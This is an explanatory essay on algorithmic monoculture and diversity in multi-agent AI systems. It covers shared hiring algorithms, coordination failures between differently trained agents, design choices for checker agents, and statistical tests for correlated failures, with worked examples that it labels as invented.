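These proofs apply to yes-or-no decisions and to examples drawn independently from one source. They explain how shared data limits the value of extra models, but they don't predict error rates for agents that write text or use tools.

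### When a better shared algorithm gives worse results

Sharing an algorithm can do harm even when it doesn't fail unexpectedly. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies two firms that hire from the same pool. Each can use its own recruiter or a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms hire in random order, and each hires one person, the highest-ranked candidate remaining on its list.

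Here is a small example with invented numbers. Anna would be worth 10 to either firm, Ben 5 and Carl 0. A recruiter ranks them correctly 80% of the time, but otherwise undervalues Anna and ranks them Ben, Carl, Anna. The algorithm makes the same mistake only 5% of the time. The two recruiters' mistakes are independent, but firms that use the algorithm get the same list. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire.

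| This firm uses | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its recruiter | 7.30 | 7.08 |
| The algorithm | 7.83 | 7.25 |

Each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each gets 7.25, less than the 7.30 each would get if they used two recruiters who make four times as many mistakes. If the algorithm undervalues Anna, both firms miss her and one hires Carl, whereas if one recruiter undervalues her, the other will probably still hire her.

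Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that produces this result, provided two conditions hold. The first is that when two independent rankings put different people at the top, the first choice on either list is better on average than the second choice on that list. The second is that a firm that hires second does better if its competitor used a less accurate ranking.

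These conditions don't always hold. Suppose the usual mistake is to overrate Carl, so that the wrong list reads Carl, Anna, Ben. With a 20% error rate, two firms that share a list hire people worth 14 in total on average. Two firms with independent lists average 13.2, because Carl is hired if either list is wrong. Under one standard model of ranking, sharing a list makes no difference.

The losses may also be small. In one of the paper's examples, the total value of the people hired is about 4% lower with the shared algorithm, and in an example with three firms, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. The result is most relevant to agents that choose from a common pool, such as coding agents looking for different bugs to fix, and less relevant to agents that vote on one answer.

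### The defence of monoculture

Raghavan later co-wrote the most detailed defence of shared algorithms, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). The paper begins with the charge that a shared algorithm shuts some people out of every job. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one under any system. They add that a shared algorithm ranks applicants in the same order for each job, so someone who narrowly misses the first will be near the top of the list for the next.

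A hiring algorithm shared by 90 firms is more likely to rank a whole social group last than 90 different algorithms are to all do so. But people can miss out without being ranked last. Someone who comes second on all 90 lists may get nothing if each firm hires a different favourite. Which system is riskier for a group depends on how biased the algorithms are, though a single algorithm is at least easier to inspect.

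Some critics say applicants should at least have a chance. Hedden and Raghavan answer that candidates don't all have equal claims to a job, and that a system with one algorithm can include randomness if fairness requires it. They also doubt that one algorithm would leave the same people unemployed every year, since a decent algorithm would take new qualifications and recent work into account.

A single algorithm gives all applicants the same target, which may encourage them to use tricks that raise their scores without improving them as candidates. Separate algorithms may instead favour people who are able to send more applications.

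Hedden and Raghavan accept that varied algorithms provide more information. Several independent assessments contain more evidence than one, and different algorithms try more options. Suppose every agent in a company picks the supplier with the best record. If a good new supplier makes one late delivery, agents with shared records may all stop using it and never discover their mistake. In simulations, groups with separate records identified the best option more often than groups with shared records. Hedden and Raghavan consider this failure to explore perhaps the strongest objection to monoculture.

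Hedden and Raghavan's main answer is to combine the varied algorithms into one. In a simulation with 1,000 candidates, firms that shared the average of many independent scores made the best hires. Firms that each used their own score came close behind, and firms that shared a single ordinary score did worst. They admit that this may be impractical, because someone has to collect all the data and build all the models. They add that firms have an incentive to look for new information when everyone else uses the same source, which should limit the damage.

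This is a good argument for making decisions with one system, but a much weaker one for training all its parts alike. The combined score works because its components make different errors. The argument about a fixed number of jobs also doesn't apply to checking work, because the number of invoices a group of agents can get wrong isn't fixed. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that a shared algorithm would probably exclude more people when the number of people chosen isn't fixed, as with film awards, which can all go to the same actor.

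### What differences cost

Agents with different training may fail to work together. In 2025, Lewis Hammond and colleagues described an experiment in which each driving agent was trained in the conventions of one of two countries. Together, agents from the two groups failed in 77.5% of scenarios, compared with 5% for models without this specialised training. An agent can follow its own country's rules perfectly and still cause a crash if the other driver follows different ones.

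Agents can develop conflicting conventions even if developers train them identically. Hengyuan Hu and colleagues illustrated this in 2020 with a game in which two players each pick one of ten levers and score if they pick the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9.

Two agents that train together soon settle on one of the nine better levers and score 1 every time. Which lever they settle on varies by chance between training runs, so agents from different runs match only one time in nine and average 0.11 points. They would score much higher if both picked the tenth lever, the only one that stands out, but training with a familiar partner gave them no reason to learn this.

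The same thing happens in more complex games, such as the card game Hanabi. Agents can score close to the maximum with the partners they trained with but very poorly with partners from another run, because their hints follow a code shared only with their training partners. Hu's team reduced the problem by randomly relabelling equivalent options during training, so that agents could not rely on arbitrary labels.

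Another approach, parameter sharing, trains one network to control all the agents. Each agent sees its own situation, and the network may also receive a label for the agent's role. If five agents play 1,000 games, the network learns from all five agents' experience, which makes training faster and gives the agents common conventions. But the agents' errors then come from the same weights, and a partner from outside the group still won't know those conventions.

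Developers can also vary an agent's training partners. In 2021, DJ Strouse and colleagues trained a set of partners with different starting weights, kept some of their early, less skilled versions, and then trained a new agent to work with all of them. In a cooperative cooking game, the new agent worked better with people than agents trained only with copies of themselves did. Varied partners teach an agent to cope with unfamiliar behaviour, but they don't necessarily make its errors different from those of other agents.

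### Which parts to share and which to vary

A company can train its agents alike in some ways and differently in others. Conventions are useful when all the agents follow them, but a checker can catch more of another agent's mistakes if it doesn't make the same ones. A bookkeeping agent and its checker can therefore use the same invoice format but learn about tax from different material.

| Part | Choice | Reason |
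|---|---|---|
| Message formats and rules for taking turns | Share | Agents need to understand one another |
| Weights of agents that do the same routine work | Usually share | One repair reaches every copy |
| Written specification | Share, after testing it for ambiguity | Different readings cause conflict, and a common misreading causes shared errors |
| Training data and base model of the checker | Vary | These can change what the checker knows |
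| Grader and answer key | Check against an outside source | A faulty grader can teach every agent the same mistake |
| Random seed, prompt or programming language | Vary if it costs little | The errors usually change less |

A model from another family is a reasonable starting point for the checker, though the previous section showed that this doesn't guarantee independence. The company should also ask the suppliers whether the models had the same teacher model.

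Two different agents may be enough if there is a safe way to stop when they disagree. Knight and Leveson report that two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps on the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its two programs gave different results. Similarly, if two agents disagreed about an invoice, a company could hold it until a person had looked at it.

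### Testing whether the variation worked

The company needs a set of cases that none of the agents has trained on, with answers from an outside source. It can then run the original pair and the varied pair on those cases. If the two agents in a pair fail on *F*₁ and *F*₂ of *T* cases, and their failures are independent, both should fail on about *F*₁*F*₂/*T* of them. The results below, for 2,000 invoices, are invented.

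| Agents | First agent fails | Second agent fails | Joint failures expected | Actual joint failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies | 100 | 100 | 5 | 60 |
| Different training, similar skill | 100 | 120 | 6 | 40 |
| Different training, much weaker checker | 100 | 400 | 20 | 70 |

The actual number of joint failures is a better measure for choosing a pair than its ratio to the number expected if the agents failed independently. The pair with the weaker checker lets through more errors than the copies do, although its ratio of 3.5, compared with 12 for the copies, makes it look the most independent. The expected number helps to explain the result.

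The fall from 60 joint failures to 40 could still be luck. Suppose 30 invoices were joint failures for both the copies and the varied pair. Switching to the varied pair then removed 30 joint failures and introduced 10 new ones. If the switch made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about twice in a thousand tests.

The company should also test easy and difficult cases separately, as Nogueira and colleagues do, because difficulty alone can make agents fail together. It should read some of the failures too. Nogueira and colleagues examined the faulty code by hand and found that programs often had the same underlying fault even when they failed on different tests. Two such programs could look more independent than they are, and fail together when the inputs change.

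Testing can't establish extremely low rates of joint failure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for software that must almost never fail, no experiment can justify assuming that separate versions fail independently. To show with 95% confidence that two agents fail together less than once in a million cases, a company would need about three million cases without a joint failure.
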